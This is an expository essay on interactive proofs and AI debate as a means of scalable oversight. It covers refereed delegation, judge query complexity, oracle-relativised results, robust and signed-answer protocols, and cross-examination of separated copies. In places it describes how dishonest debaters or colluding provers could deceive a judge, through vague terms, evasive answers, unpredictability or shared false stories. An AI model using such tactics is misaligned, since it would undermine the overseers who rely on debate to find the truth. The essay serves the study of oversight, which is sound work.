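The method that worked on the primes also settles disputes about what a computer program does. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) developed it for a client who hires several cloud servers to run a program and trusts none of them. This approach, called refereed delegation, gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

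Suppose two servers run the same program for 1,048,576 steps and report different results. The client asks both for the state of the computation, meaning the contents of its memory and its place in the program, after 524,288 steps. If the two states match, the servers diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Either way, the client now has a stretch half as long, which begins at a state the servers agree on and ends at one they dispute. After 20 halvings the stretch is a single step. The client carries out that step itself and sees which server got it wrong.

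This works because the honest server reports only true states, so any state that both servers agree on must be true. The client's one step therefore starts from a true state, and its result matches the honest server's. The client has compared 20 pairs of states and computed one step instead of more than a million. A program twice as long would need only one more comparison.

Comparing states could itself take a lot of computation if the memory is large. The servers therefore send hashes, short fingerprints of the data computed so that nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint. The guarantee then holds only against cheaters with realistic computing power. A longer account by the same researchers, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a working prototype for Windows programs, and reports that it was efficient for both sides in tests on live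 cloud servers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' single-prover protocol saves the verifier little work when each step of a computation depends on the one before. Refereed delegation handles such computations well, since it requires only a sequence of states. The program must be deterministic, because if it made random choices, two honest servers could start from the same state and reach different ones.

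Chandra and colleagues had used halving to prove their theorem. A program with polynomial memory may run for 2ⁿ steps, but each of its states is short enough to send in a message, and n halvings reduce the run to one step. A debate of polynomial length is therefore enough to check an exponentially long computation.

### How little the judge has to read

In a halving debate, a judge who follows every round reads the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much the judge could skip. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to rule correctly whenever the honest side plays perfectly. The debate itself can be any length.

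For example, suppose the input is a million bits and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. A judge working alone has to read every bit, because changing any one of them changes the answer. In the debate, Alice claims that the number is even and keeps a running record by writing "even" or "odd" after each bit. If she is lying, either her last entry contradicts her claim or some entry does not follow from the previous entry and the bit it follows. Bob names the place where this happens, which takes 20 bits because there are a million places. The judge then reads the entry there, the entry before it and one bit of the input, for a total of 23 bits.

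In any debate whose judge follows a known procedure, Alice can write out every intermediate result of the judge's calculation after the ordinary debate ends, and Bob can name one that is wrong. If the calculation takes m logic gates, the judge reads log₂ m bits to find the gate Bob named and three more to check it. For a polynomial-time judge, log₂ m grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

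The main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice, meaning a hint that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. The proof uses the advice to show that every question such a judge can settle is in PSPACE/poly. A judge that reads so few bits has only polynomially many places it could ever look, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything it might do, and that table serves as the advice.

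There is also a lower limit on the number of reads a judge needs. Each read can depend on what the earlier ones showed, so a judge who makes ℓ reads has up to 2^ℓ − 1 places it might read. If the answer depends on all n input bits, those places must include every bit, so the judge needs at least log₂ n reads. Randomness hardly helps, since a judge who tosses coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads.

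For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that about 43 queries are enough if the judge's calculation takes n² gates. They say that only around 20 are required however complex the problem is, but 20 is the lower limit. It is very hard to establish whether natural problems need more than that. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 queries would show that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound proved so far for an explicit problem is about 5n.

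Debate is attractive for oversight because human attention is scarcer than model output. Alice's record is at least as long as the calculation it describes, but the judge reads almost none of it. However, in the theorem each bit has an agreed meaning, and both debaters know exactly which rule connects it to its neighbours. Nobody can write out such rules for a person reading a legal argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges whose workings are opaque, such as language models, among their open problems, along with human value judgements and debaters of limited ability. They also leave open whether debates between real language models follow the logarithmic pattern at all.

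### A judge with almost no memory

Debate can also make up for a judge's lack of memory. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, shows that a judge whose memory does not grow with the input can decide any problem in P by reading a debate and tossing a fixed number of coins. The chance of error can be made as small as one likes, even if running forever counts as an error.

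The debaters simulate a computation that uses several pointers into the input, and Alice keeps reporting which symbol each pointer is on. The judge has only enough memory to follow one pointer, so it secretly picks one at the start of each round and rejects Alice's claim if she misreports that pointer's symbol. If she misreports a different one, the judge doesn't notice, but Bob can concede the round to keep the false report from making the simulation run forever. With four pointers, Gezer's bound implies that the judge has at least a one-in-eight chance of catching a false report in each round, so Alice's chance of getting false reports past the judge in 35 rounds is below 1%.

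Here the judge does need randomness, and the debaters must not learn which pointer it picked. The corresponding one-prover construction, which Gezer credits to Say and Yakaryılmaz, covers only the problems in NL, such as whether a map has a route between two places. For these problems, a computer can check a "yes" while remembering little more than its current position. NL is contained in P, and most theorists think it is smaller.

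### Private questions

So far, each debater has seen everything the other wrote. In a refereed game, a model that Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced, the judge exchanges private messages with each of two competing provers. Kol and Raz (2014) summarise the results on this model in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. Feige and Kilian showed that with one round of private questions the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that with polynomially many rounds the judge can decide every problem in EXP. Koller and Megiddo's work on solving games shows that the judge cannot decide any problem outside EXP with polynomially many rounds.

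If PSPACE and EXP differ, an ordinary debate can't decide every problem in EXP, because a program that runs for exponential time may also use exponential memory. Halving then fails because the midpoint state is too long to send. Hashes would shorten it, but a prover with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same hash. The debaters could instead argue about one memory cell. Its content depends on a few cells one step earlier, so Alice states what those contained, Bob disputes one of them, and they continue back towards the start. Chandra and colleagues used a game like this to show that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit solve exactly the problems in EXP. But the game takes as many rounds as the program has steps.

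In Feige and Kilian's "Making games short", the judge questions the two provers privately, so it can compare what they say about the same enormous computation without either knowing what it asked the other. A lying prover that doesn't know which points the judge will compare cannot fit its story to them. Like sumcheck, the method turns the computation into polynomials and relies on random questions. To decide the larger class, the judge therefore gives up the simplicity it gained from a public debate.

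Privacy also prevents a computer from solving the game by working backwards from the end, as it can in a public debate, where both players fully know each position. In a refereed game, as in poker, a player has to play the same way in all the positions it can't tell apart, and its best strategy may be to choose at random. Koller and Megiddo gave a method for finding optimal strategies in such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. A refereed game with polynomially many rounds has an exponentially large tree, so the upper bound is EXP.

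On easier problems, private questions save communication. Kol and Raz consider circuits with d layers. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for a single prover needs rounds and communication roughly proportional to d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With two competing provers, Kol and Raz need only r rounds, for any r one chooses, and communication proportional to the r-th root of d, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a circuit a million layers deep, the depth multiplies the communication by a million with one round, a thousand with two and a hundred with three.

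### Whether the honest side can win

All of these results assume that a capable prover argues for the truth. Kol and Raz explicitly assume that the prover who is right follows the protocol and only the other is untrusted. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which uses two competing provers to assess the quality of machine-learning models, also assumes that one of them is honest.

Chen and colleagues object that AI systems may not meet this condition. They argue that debate needs two equally able models with a proper incentive to debate, and that one of them must be truthful. They worry most about the truthfulness requirement.

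Irving and colleagues proposed an answer to this in 2018. In their version of debate, each model chooses what to argue for, and both may choose the same answer. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model whose only goal is to win will tell the truth, because a lie gives its opponent an easy victory. The competition then produces truthfulness, so the models need not be truthful beforehand. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their claim is empirical and may hold in some settings and not in others, and Chen and colleagues take this as the weak point. Experiments that assign the two answers, as Michael and colleagues' did, guarantee that one side argues for the truth but not that it argues well.

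The requirement of equal ability is too strong for some protocols and about right for others. In refereed delegation, the honest server only has to run the program, and a rival with a thousand times its computing power gains nothing unless it can break the hash function. But if two debaters settle who is winning a game of Go by playing on, a weak player in a winning position can easily lose to a strong one. Refuting a lie is therefore easy when the honest side can compute the right reply by a known method, but it can be as hard as the original problem when finding the reply takes skill.

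Small weaknesses also add up over a long debate. If the honest side in a 20-round halving has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each round, it has only about an 82% chance of finishing without one.

The digit experiment gives some direct evidence on the central claim. Its two players were search programs with the same computing budget, so they had equal ability. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel, but 74.4% when the liar could leave its answer open and adapt. With four pixels, the rate fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. The difficulty of lying therefore depends a good deal on the rules, particularly on whether they commit the liar to one story early. The halving protocols do this in every round, since each answer commits the liar to a number or a state that can be tested in the next round.

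A weak opponent can make a debate nearly useless even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the claim is that every way of setting 20 variables to 0 or 1 leaves at least one of them at 0. This is false, but the only counterexample sets all of them to 1. Bob refutes the claim every time if he understands it, but only about once in a million games if he plays at random. A judge who instead questions a lone prover by sumcheck, using a prime just over a million, would accept the same false claim at most 0.002% of the time.

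## Why treating human judgement as an oracle changes the comparison

Sumcheck requires a formula that the verifier can evaluate at any point. Overseers of AI systems often have no such formula. For instance, a passage might count as correct if a competent reader would approve it. Theorists model such a reader as an oracle, which takes a passage and returns yes or no.

### Where sumcheck stops

Take a document with four passages, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let b be 1 for a passage the judge would reject and 0 for one the judge would approve. The document is flawless exactly when the four values of b add up to zero. To prove this by sumcheck, the prover and verifier need a polynomial that agrees with b on the four passages, and the simplest is:

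b(x, y) = b₀₀(1 − x)(1 − y) + b₀₁(1 − x)y + b₁₀x(1 − y) + b₁₁xy

The polynomial is zero everywhere for a flawless document and xy if only passage 11 is bad. Modulo 101, that single bad passage makes the polynomial nonzero at 98% of points.

The problem is the last step, where the verifier has to calculate a value such as b(10, 7) for itself. The judge can't help, because there is no passage (10, 7) to read. The verifier could use the formula, which here becomes 54b₀₀ − 63b₀₁ − 60b₁₀ + 70b₁₁, but that requires all four verdicts. For a million passages it would require a million verdicts, so the judge would have to read the whole document. The prover could supply the value instead, but the verifier couldn't check it.

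A language model acting as judge is different, because anyone who has its weights can write it out as arithmetic. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites cryptographic proofs that already cover the outputs of large language models. In principle, a single prover could prove that a particular judge model approves every passage. But if the model is standing in for human readers, someone still has to ask people whether it judges as they would.

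### One bad passage in a million

Suppose that a document has 1,000,000 passages, one of which is bad, and an AI system claims that a judge would approve them all. The judge has time to read 100. If the judge picks them at random, the chance of finding the bad one is 1 in 10,000. If an opponent has found the bad passage and names it, the judge reads that one passage and rejects the claim.

The judge cannot do better by asking the lone prover cleverer questions. Suppose the document is flawless and the prover is honest. Whatever the judge asks, and over however many rounds, the judge reads at most 100 passages, so there is some passage that the judge reads in at most one conversation in 10,000. If that passage is replaced with a bad one, a cheating prover can give exactly the answers the honest prover would have given about the flawless document, and the judge will notice nothing without reading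 the replaced passage. A judge who always accepts the flawless document therefore accepts the flawed one with probability at least 0.9999.

The argument assumes that the verdict on one passage reveals nothing about the others, which is true of an arbitrary oracle. But in a real contract, a bad clause may contradict a good one, and a judge who reads the good one may become suspicious.

If passages are numbered with n bits, a document can have 2ⁿ of them. Asking whether they are all good is a problem in coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" has a short proof, in this case the number of a bad passage. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some problems in coNP have no interactive proof with one prover. "Relative to" an oracle means that the prover and verifier can both consult it.

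Fortnow then helped to invent sumcheck, which lets a single prover handle every problem in coNP when there is no oracle. Complexity theorists had generally taken a result like the one from 1988 as a sign that known methods could not settle a question. Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that IP = PSPACE surprised the field partly for this reason.

IP does not contain all of PSPACE relative to a random oracle, so the oracle need not be specially constructed. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that coNP, which is part of PSPACE, is not contained in IP for almost all oracles. This means that the result holds with probability one if coin tosses determine the oracle's answers. The hypothesis in the title, which they attribute to Bennett and Gill, was that any relationship between classes that holds for almost all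 oracles also holds without one.

Chang and colleagues extended their results to several provers who work together. The flawed document illustrates why this is possible, since all the provers can answer as if it had no flaw. The judge can catch the lie only if someone gains by exposing it.

Debate, by contrast, reaches PSPACE relative to every oracle. In the game where Alice and Bob set the variables of a formula, the formula may contain calls to the oracle, which the judge makes when evaluating the formula at the end. The debaters choose only 0s and 1s, so the oracle can answer every call. In the document example, Bob's choices give the number of the bad passage, and the judge makes one call.

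The result that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties have access to the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. One prover can establish everything that debate can when there is no oracle, but debate can establish more with a random oracle. This advantage is proven without assuming any conjecture such as NP ≠ PSPACE.

### A rule of thumb for AI safety

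Chen and colleagues quote a 2025 claim by the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that the verifiers will be people, and human judgement can't be converted into a polynomial. On this view, the equality between one prover and debate has little bearing on human oversight, and the results with oracles are the relevant ones.

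The team calls this a heuristic and has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. It allows that somebody may find an application that breaks the rule, which could be good news because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The team also limits the rule to settings where something like a person does the checking. This excludes the greatest-common-divisor proofs of Amit and colleagues, because a short program can verify them completely.

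Holding relative to every oracle is a necessary condition for a debate theorem, but not a sufficient one. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition. A theorem can therefore meet the condition and still assume an opponent that always finds the bad passage.

### Claims with short proofs that are expensive to check

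In the document example, the lone prover has no short proof. Even when a claim has a short proof, checking it may take many calls to the oracle.

Chiesa and colleagues illustrate this with a table in which each row is a possible molecule and each column is a laboratory test. The claim is that some molecule passes every test. The prover can name the molecule, but the verifier still has to run the tests. If there are 1,000 tests and the verifier runs 100 at random, a molecule that fails only one of the 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing all 100.

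In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that there is no general way around this with a single prover. Chiesa and colleagues describe this result as ruling out succinct verification relative to a random oracle, where "succinct" means that the verifier needs much less time and far fewer oracle queries than the computation itself. Adding more rounds of questions does not help, and neither does assuming that cheating provers have only polynomial computing time. For claims without an oracle, that assumption does allow very short proofs of any statement in NP, and such proofs are already widely used.

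Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the instability of the computation. If the output depends on every oracle answer being correct, the verifier has to check every answer. Debate avoids this because an opponent can point to the failed test.

### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues respond by looking for less fragile computations. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of its oracle answers change.

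Suppose ε is 5% and a prover gives a list of verdicts on a million passages. If at most 5% of the verdicts are wrong, the output is still right. If more than 5% are wrong, 100 random checks miss all of them with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, which is 20 here, and doesn't depend on the length of the document. Twenty checks would catch a list this inaccurate about 64% of the time, and 90 would catch it 99% of the time.

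For a document, the judge can simply sample the passages. A protocol becomes necessary when the questions themselves come out of a long computation, for instance when an AI system assesses a report by asking people about it and chooses later questions in the light of earlier answers. The fastest of the robust protocols works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation and writes down every question and answer. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, so that it cannot change the list later.
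2. The prover proves that it knows a list that matches the hash and that makes the computation end in "pass". This step involves no oracle, because the answers come from the list, so the usual cryptographic proofs work.
3. The verifier picks random places in the list. The prover reveals those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

The prover has to send the hash before it learns which places the verifier will check, just as a prover in sumcheck has to send its polynomial before it sees the random number.

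A prover with unlimited computing power could find a second list with the same hash, so Chen and colleagues also give protocols that don't use cryptography. In these, the verifier can read a few places in the long list of questions and answers and reject it if it is far from every valid list.

This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Changing one early answer can change which questions are asked later, even if the final output is robust. A cheating prover could exploit this by switching between nearly correct versions of the early answers, depending on which entries the verifier asks to see. To prevent this, the prover has to send checksums of each level of questions and answers at the start, and then prove that everything it uses later matches them.

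The next table compares the four protocols, leaving out logarithmic factors and the overhead of extra certainty. D is the depth of the computation (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps), and d is the number of levels of questions.

| Setting | Cheating provers it stops | Oracle queries by the verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | 1/ε | D |
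| Robust computation, d levels of questions | All | d/ε | d × D |
| Robust computation, d levels of questions | Polynomial-time only | 1/ε | Fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle, any computation | Polynomial-time only | 1 | Almost fixed |

A verifier that makes few oracle queries can still have a lot of work to do. In the two protocols that stop all cheating provers, its running time includes a term equal to ε times the depth D times the number of oracle calls in the computation. With a million calls and ε = 5%, this term is 50,000D. A trusted program can do this part of the work, so people only have to answer the sampled questions.

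### When robustness is a fair assumption

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. This is a good argument against the claim that a judge would approve all million passages of a document, since a judge who wrongly rejects one good passage in a thousand would reject about 1,000 passages even if the document were flawless.

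In some documents, one bad passage is enough to make the whole document bad. A contract with one clause that gives away ownership of the company is a bad contract, even if the other 999,999 clauses are sound. Chen and colleagues' contract example requires every passage to be correct, so it is not robust as it stands.

One suggestion is that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well for a single question: with 101 people, any 50 answers can change without altering a unanimous result. But it does not make the claim about a million passages robust. Five readers per passage give five million answers, and changing three of them is enough to turn a rejected passage into an approved one. The computation therefore tolerates at most two changes, which makes 1/ε equal to 2.5 million, and having one person read the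 whole document would take less work.

The other option is to weaken the claim, for example to "at least 90% of the passages are good". Even this is robust only for documents away from the threshold, since one changed verdict can decide the result for a document at exactly 90%. A judge who samples passages can reliably tell a document with 95% good passages from one with 85%, which may be enough for assigning a training score.

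### Oracles with algebraic structure

The last row of the table replaces robustness with a requirement that the oracle be a low-degree polynomial that can be queried at any point, including points such as (10, 7).

The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers it claims to have received. It then proves that the computation accepts given these answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the prover for the values of both polynomials there, and asks the oracle the resulting question. If even one claimed answer is false, the answer polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so a single query will almost certainly reveal a mismatch.

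Chen and colleagues give a database as an example, since there is a standard way to extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. As with the four passages, the extended value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so the database's operator has to calculate it and the verifier has to trust the result. A human reader cannot answer queries for such values. The paper presents the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

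Irving makes a related point about debate protocols that need evidence spread over many independent places. Extending a problem to a finite field always spreads the evidence, but he calls this silly and rules it out by requiring the first debater to know how to answer the claims that come up.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues change the oracle so that it returns each answer with a digital signature on the question and answer together. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one.

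The prover runs the computation and keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. The verifier can now check that the steps follow the rules and the signatures are valid with an ordinary computation, without consulting the oracle. The prover can therefore use a standard cryptographic proof, which is short however long the record is. To cheat in the document example, the prover would need a signed approval for the bad passage, which it cannot forge. So a single prover can establish the claim about all million passages even though the computation is not robust.

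The drawback is that somebody has to answer every question and sign each answer. If the oracle is a database or a program, trusted hardware can do this easily. If it is a person who takes two minutes over each passage, a million passages take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. In a debate, an AI system that can predict the judge's verdicts avoids this work, because the judge reads only the disputed passage. Predictions can't replace signed answers, because they don't come with a signature. Signing makes more sense when many parties want to check the same result, since each judgement has to be made only once.

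The signer also has to be trustworthy. Chiesa and colleagues assume that it signs only genuine answers and keeps its key private.

Their main purpose was to keep data confidential, and an opponent does not help with that. Suppose a company wants to convince a partner that its molecule passes every test, but without revealing the molecule's structure. This is impossible in general if the test results are unsigned, because a cheating company could choose a molecule at random and behave as if it had passed. The partner could detect this only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing what it is.

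Chiesa and colleagues extend this result to debate. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the company's debater knows it, the opponent and the judge are together in the same position as the partner, and must learn the structure to catch a lie. With signed results, the company can prove its claim without revealing anything else about the molecule.

### What each method costs

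The table below applies the methods to the million-passage document.

| Method | What has to be true | Judgements needed to check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with a lone prover | Nothing further | Nearly all 1,000,000 for a reliable check |
| Debate | An opponent finds the bad passage and names it | 1 |
| Robust computation | Up to 5% of verdicts can change without affecting the result | About 100, but a single bad passage no longer counts |
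| Low-degree oracle | The judge can answer at points that are not passages | 1, but no person can give it |
| Signed answers | A trustworthy person signs every verdict | 1,000,000 by the signer and none by the verifier |

For human judges, the realistic choice is usually between debate and a robust version of the question. Debate should have its largest advantage when the answer depends on a few details that the judge would be unlikely to find alone, like the invoice in "The Cool War". When a wrong answer involves mistakes throughout, a judge who has only one prover and checks at random should do nearly as well, without relying on an opponent's skill.

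### Forecasts and other questions without a computation

All of these protocols check the output of a computation that consults an oracle, and many important questions don't seem to have such a computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could support an argument that an AI system is safe. An online commenter on the sketch objects that the most important questions will be forecasts, such as whether deploying the next version of the system will do good or harm. The commenter argues that answering them would require simulating a world that is too complex for shortcuts and that includes the AI system itself, and doesn't see how a debate could come close to proving such an answer.

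In these theorems, correctness means agreement with the oracle's answers. The provers argue over what a definite procedure would conclude if somebody carried it out in full, so they don't have to prove that the deployment will go well. The procedure might split the forecast into thousands of smaller questions, put each to a person and combine the answers by a fixed rule, which is a computation even if nobody could ever finish it.

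Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation. The debaters choose which branch to follow, although in principle one could follow them all. Parts of the computation can be ordinary software, as a reply in the same discussion points out, so specialists who understand part of a subject can formalise it and leave fewer questions to human judgement.

This answers the objection mathematically, but the procedure's conclusion may still be a bad forecast. Suppose everyone who answers questions about a new carbon tax overestimates how quickly firms will adapt. The full procedure then gives a confident but wrong forecast, and the side defending it is "honest" in the theorems' sense.

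Irving accepts the point and splits the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full computation is safe, even with small perturbations, and the second is whether training for debate produces one of these safe versions. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may already be unsafe, however well the training works. Buhl and colleagues address this by assuming good human input. Another commenter doubts that this is enough, because it is unclear whether even an ideal debate with a reasonable human judge would find the truth in the cases that matter.

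The objection applies equally to a lone prover and to two competing ones, since both setups rely on the same human answers. But the structure of the forecast matters. A forecast that averages thousands of independent estimates is fairly robust, so a lone prover with random checks may be adequate. If the forecast is a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, one bad step ruins it, and a judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 10% chance of finding that step.

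## What cross-examining separated copies adds

A judge who questions a lone prover catches a lie only if it spreads widely enough for a random check to hit it, and a judge in a debate relies on an opponent to find the lie. Questioning several provers separately can catch a lie even if they are all on the same side, because a prover that can't see the others' questions has to answer as if from a table fixed in advance.

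### Eight clauses and two provers

Suppose the variables x, y and z are each 0 or 1. The clause "x or y or not z" is false only when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1. There are eight ways to place the "nots", and each gives a clause that is false for a different one of the eight settings of the variables. Every setting therefore makes exactly one clause false, so no setting makes all eight true.

Suppose two provers claim that such a setting exists. The verifier tests them like this:

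1. It picks one of the eight clauses at random and asks one prover, the clause prover, for values of x, y and z that make the clause true.
2. It picks one of the three variables at random and asks the other, the variable prover, for its value. It does not mention the clause.
3. It accepts if the clause is true and the two provers agree on the variable.

The variable prover sees only a letter, so its possible answers form a table, such as x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1. This table makes the clause "x or not y or not z" false, and the verifier picks that clause with probability 1/8. To satisfy it, the clause prover must depart from the table on at least one variable, and the verifier asks about that variable with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/24. If the verifier makes fresh random choices each time, they survive 100 rounds with probability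 at most (23/24)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.014.

Tossing coins together beforehand doesn't help the provers, because each outcome gives some table and the bound of 1/24 applies to every table.

If the provers can talk during the test, they never fail, because the clause prover can tell the variable prover which values it gave. A single prover that answers both questions never fails either, because it can make up values that satisfy the clause and repeat one of them when the verifier asks.

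### Why several provers reach NEXP

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced proofs with several provers in 1988. The provers have unlimited computing power and may agree on any strategy beforehand, including a list of shared random numbers. Once the questions start, each prover's replies can depend only on the claim, the agreed strategy and its own conversation with the verifier. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP, meaning that a verifier can check exactly the problems in NEXP this way. NEXP is probably larger than PSPACE, the class of problems a verifier can check with a single prover.

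The verifier can't go beyond NEXP. A prover's strategy is a table with a reply to every sequence of questions, and a polynomial-time verifier can ask at most exponentially many different sequences, so the tables together are an exponentially long proof. A machine with exponential time can check this proof by running through all the verifier's coin tosses and counting how often the verifier accepts.

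Reaching all of NEXP is harder. With m clauses instead of eight, a test like the one above is only guaranteed to catch a lie with probability 1/(3m). That is one in three million for a million clauses, and problems in NEXP can involve exponentially many. Babai and colleagues solve this by requiring the provers to encode their whole table as a low-degree polynomial. The verifier then uses a form of sumcheck to test all the clauses at once. At the end of the test, the verifier needs the polynomial's value at a random point. It can't calculate this value because the table is exponentially long, so it asks a prover. It compares answers from separated provers to make sure that they all come from one polynomial fixed in advance.

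Like sumcheck, this proof fails when the clauses involve an oracle. MIP = NEXP does not relativise, and relative to a random oracle, separated provers can't prove every statement in NEXP. The equality holds if the verifier can also query a low-degree version of the oracle, but a human reader can't supply that version.

Separating the provers makes their answers agree with one another, but it doesn't make those answers true. Agreement is enough to expose a false claim in the eight-clause test, because no table makes all the clauses true. But provers who defend a flawed document can agree that every passage is good.

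If the provers share entangled quantum particles, they can correlate their answers without exchanging messages, and the class of problems the verifier can check grows to RE, the problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in finite time. Ji and colleagues proved this result, MIP* = RE, in 2020.

### Cross-examination in debate

Separation came into AI debate because of a practical problem. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019 on short but tricky physics questions. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, but in the early debates even clever, motivated judges were unreliable after about an hour. The researchers then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim at a time, but the 250-character limit on arguments forced both honest and dishonest debaters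 to use vague terms.

One debate was about what happens to the water level when air escapes from a large bubble in a floating iceberg. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement doesn't necessarily. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater could therefore choose whichever meaning suited the objection.

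Barnes and colleagues propose cross-examination as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of its opponent taken from when the opponent wrote the disputed text, so the copy has no access to anything that came later. The debater can ask several times, say ten, and choose which exchange to show the judge.

An honest debater can ask an early copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says yes, the debater attacks the claim about displacement, and if it says no, the debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If different copies give different answers, the debater can show the judge the contradiction.

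A copy may also refuse to give a clear answer. Barnes and colleagues hope that the questioner can rephrase the question and then show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. They acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two for experiments with people. One partner leaves the room and later answers the question after reading the debate only up to the disputed text. If the opposing debater's partner can tell this answer from the original debater's, the original debater probably changed the story, and the original debater's team loses. One commenter pointed out that a team with less than an even chance of winning should always make this challenge, since a blind guess succeeds half the time. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the idea.

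### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Barnes and colleagues explain the theoretical gain with a program that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has a memory too large to describe in the debate. In an ordinary debate, the dishonest side can describe each halfway state vaguely and settle the details later to suit the challenge. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask an early copy of the dishonest side for any single bit of any state, and so can proceed as if that side had written out all the states at the start.

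Suppose a formula has 2¹⁰⁰ variables and about as many clauses, each with three different variables. Nobody can write it down, but a small circuit describes it. Given a clause's number, the circuit returns the clause's three variables and which of them are negated. Every problem in NEXP reduces to deciding whether some setting of the variables makes all the clauses of such a formula true. Alice claims that such a setting exists, and Bob denies it.

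1. Alice makes her claim, and the judge saves a copy of her at that moment.
2. Bob names a clause by its number.
3. The judge runs the circuit to find the clause's three variables.
4. The judge starts three fresh copies of Alice from the saved one and asks each for the value of one variable. No copy sees the clause or the other questions.
5. The judge puts the three values into the clause. Alice wins if it is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

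If some setting of the variables makes every clause true, Alice picks one such setting before she makes her claim, and all her copies answer from it. She then wins whichever clause Bob names.

Suppose there is no such setting. The copies start from the same state and each sees only the name of a variable, so their answers come from a table with one value for each variable. This table is a setting of all the variables, so it makes at least one clause false, and Bob wins by naming that clause.

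The side that is right can therefore always force a win, and the judge has only run a small circuit and read three bits.

This assumes that a copy always gives the same answer to the same question. If the copies answer randomly, the table can hold the more likely answer for each variable, and Bob can name a clause that this table makes false. The judge asks ten copies about each variable in the clause, and Alice loses if any two disagree about the same variable. She wins only if, for at least one of the three variables, all ten copies give the less likely answer, which happens with probability at most 3/1024, or about 0.3%.

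The proof uses no polynomials, so it relativises. If the clauses depend on an oracle, the judge consults it about the single clause that Bob names. NEXP is only a lower bound on what the procedure can decide, just as the classes given for all the proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* are lower bounds. The judge also gets the right answer when no setting satisfies all the clauses, so the debate can decide the complement of every NEXP problem too. Most theorists believe that some of these complements lie outside NEXP.

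### The assumption of optimal play

MIP = NEXP holds even if the separated provers collude throughout. Debate with cross-examination needs the stronger assumption of zero-sum optimal play, meaning that one side wins exactly when the other loses and both play perfectly. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ clauses might be false, so the debate works only if Bob wants to expose Alice and can find that clause.

Bob also has to know Alice's table. Suppose that in the eight-clause game, Alice picks one of the eight possible tables at random, and her copies know which one but Bob doesn't. Any clause he names then has only a one in eight chance of being false. He can learn the table by first questioning her copies about all three variables, but if there were 2¹⁰⁰ variables, only a debater with unlimited computing power could ask about them all.

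Barnes and colleagues assume that this problem does not arise, because the two debaters are copies of the same system and know everything the other knows. But this creates a different problem, because a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy, while staying consistent with its own copies. They compare this situation to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, partners lose unless they make the same move, and neither team can coordinate in secret. They suspect that such games have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that training on them could be unstable.

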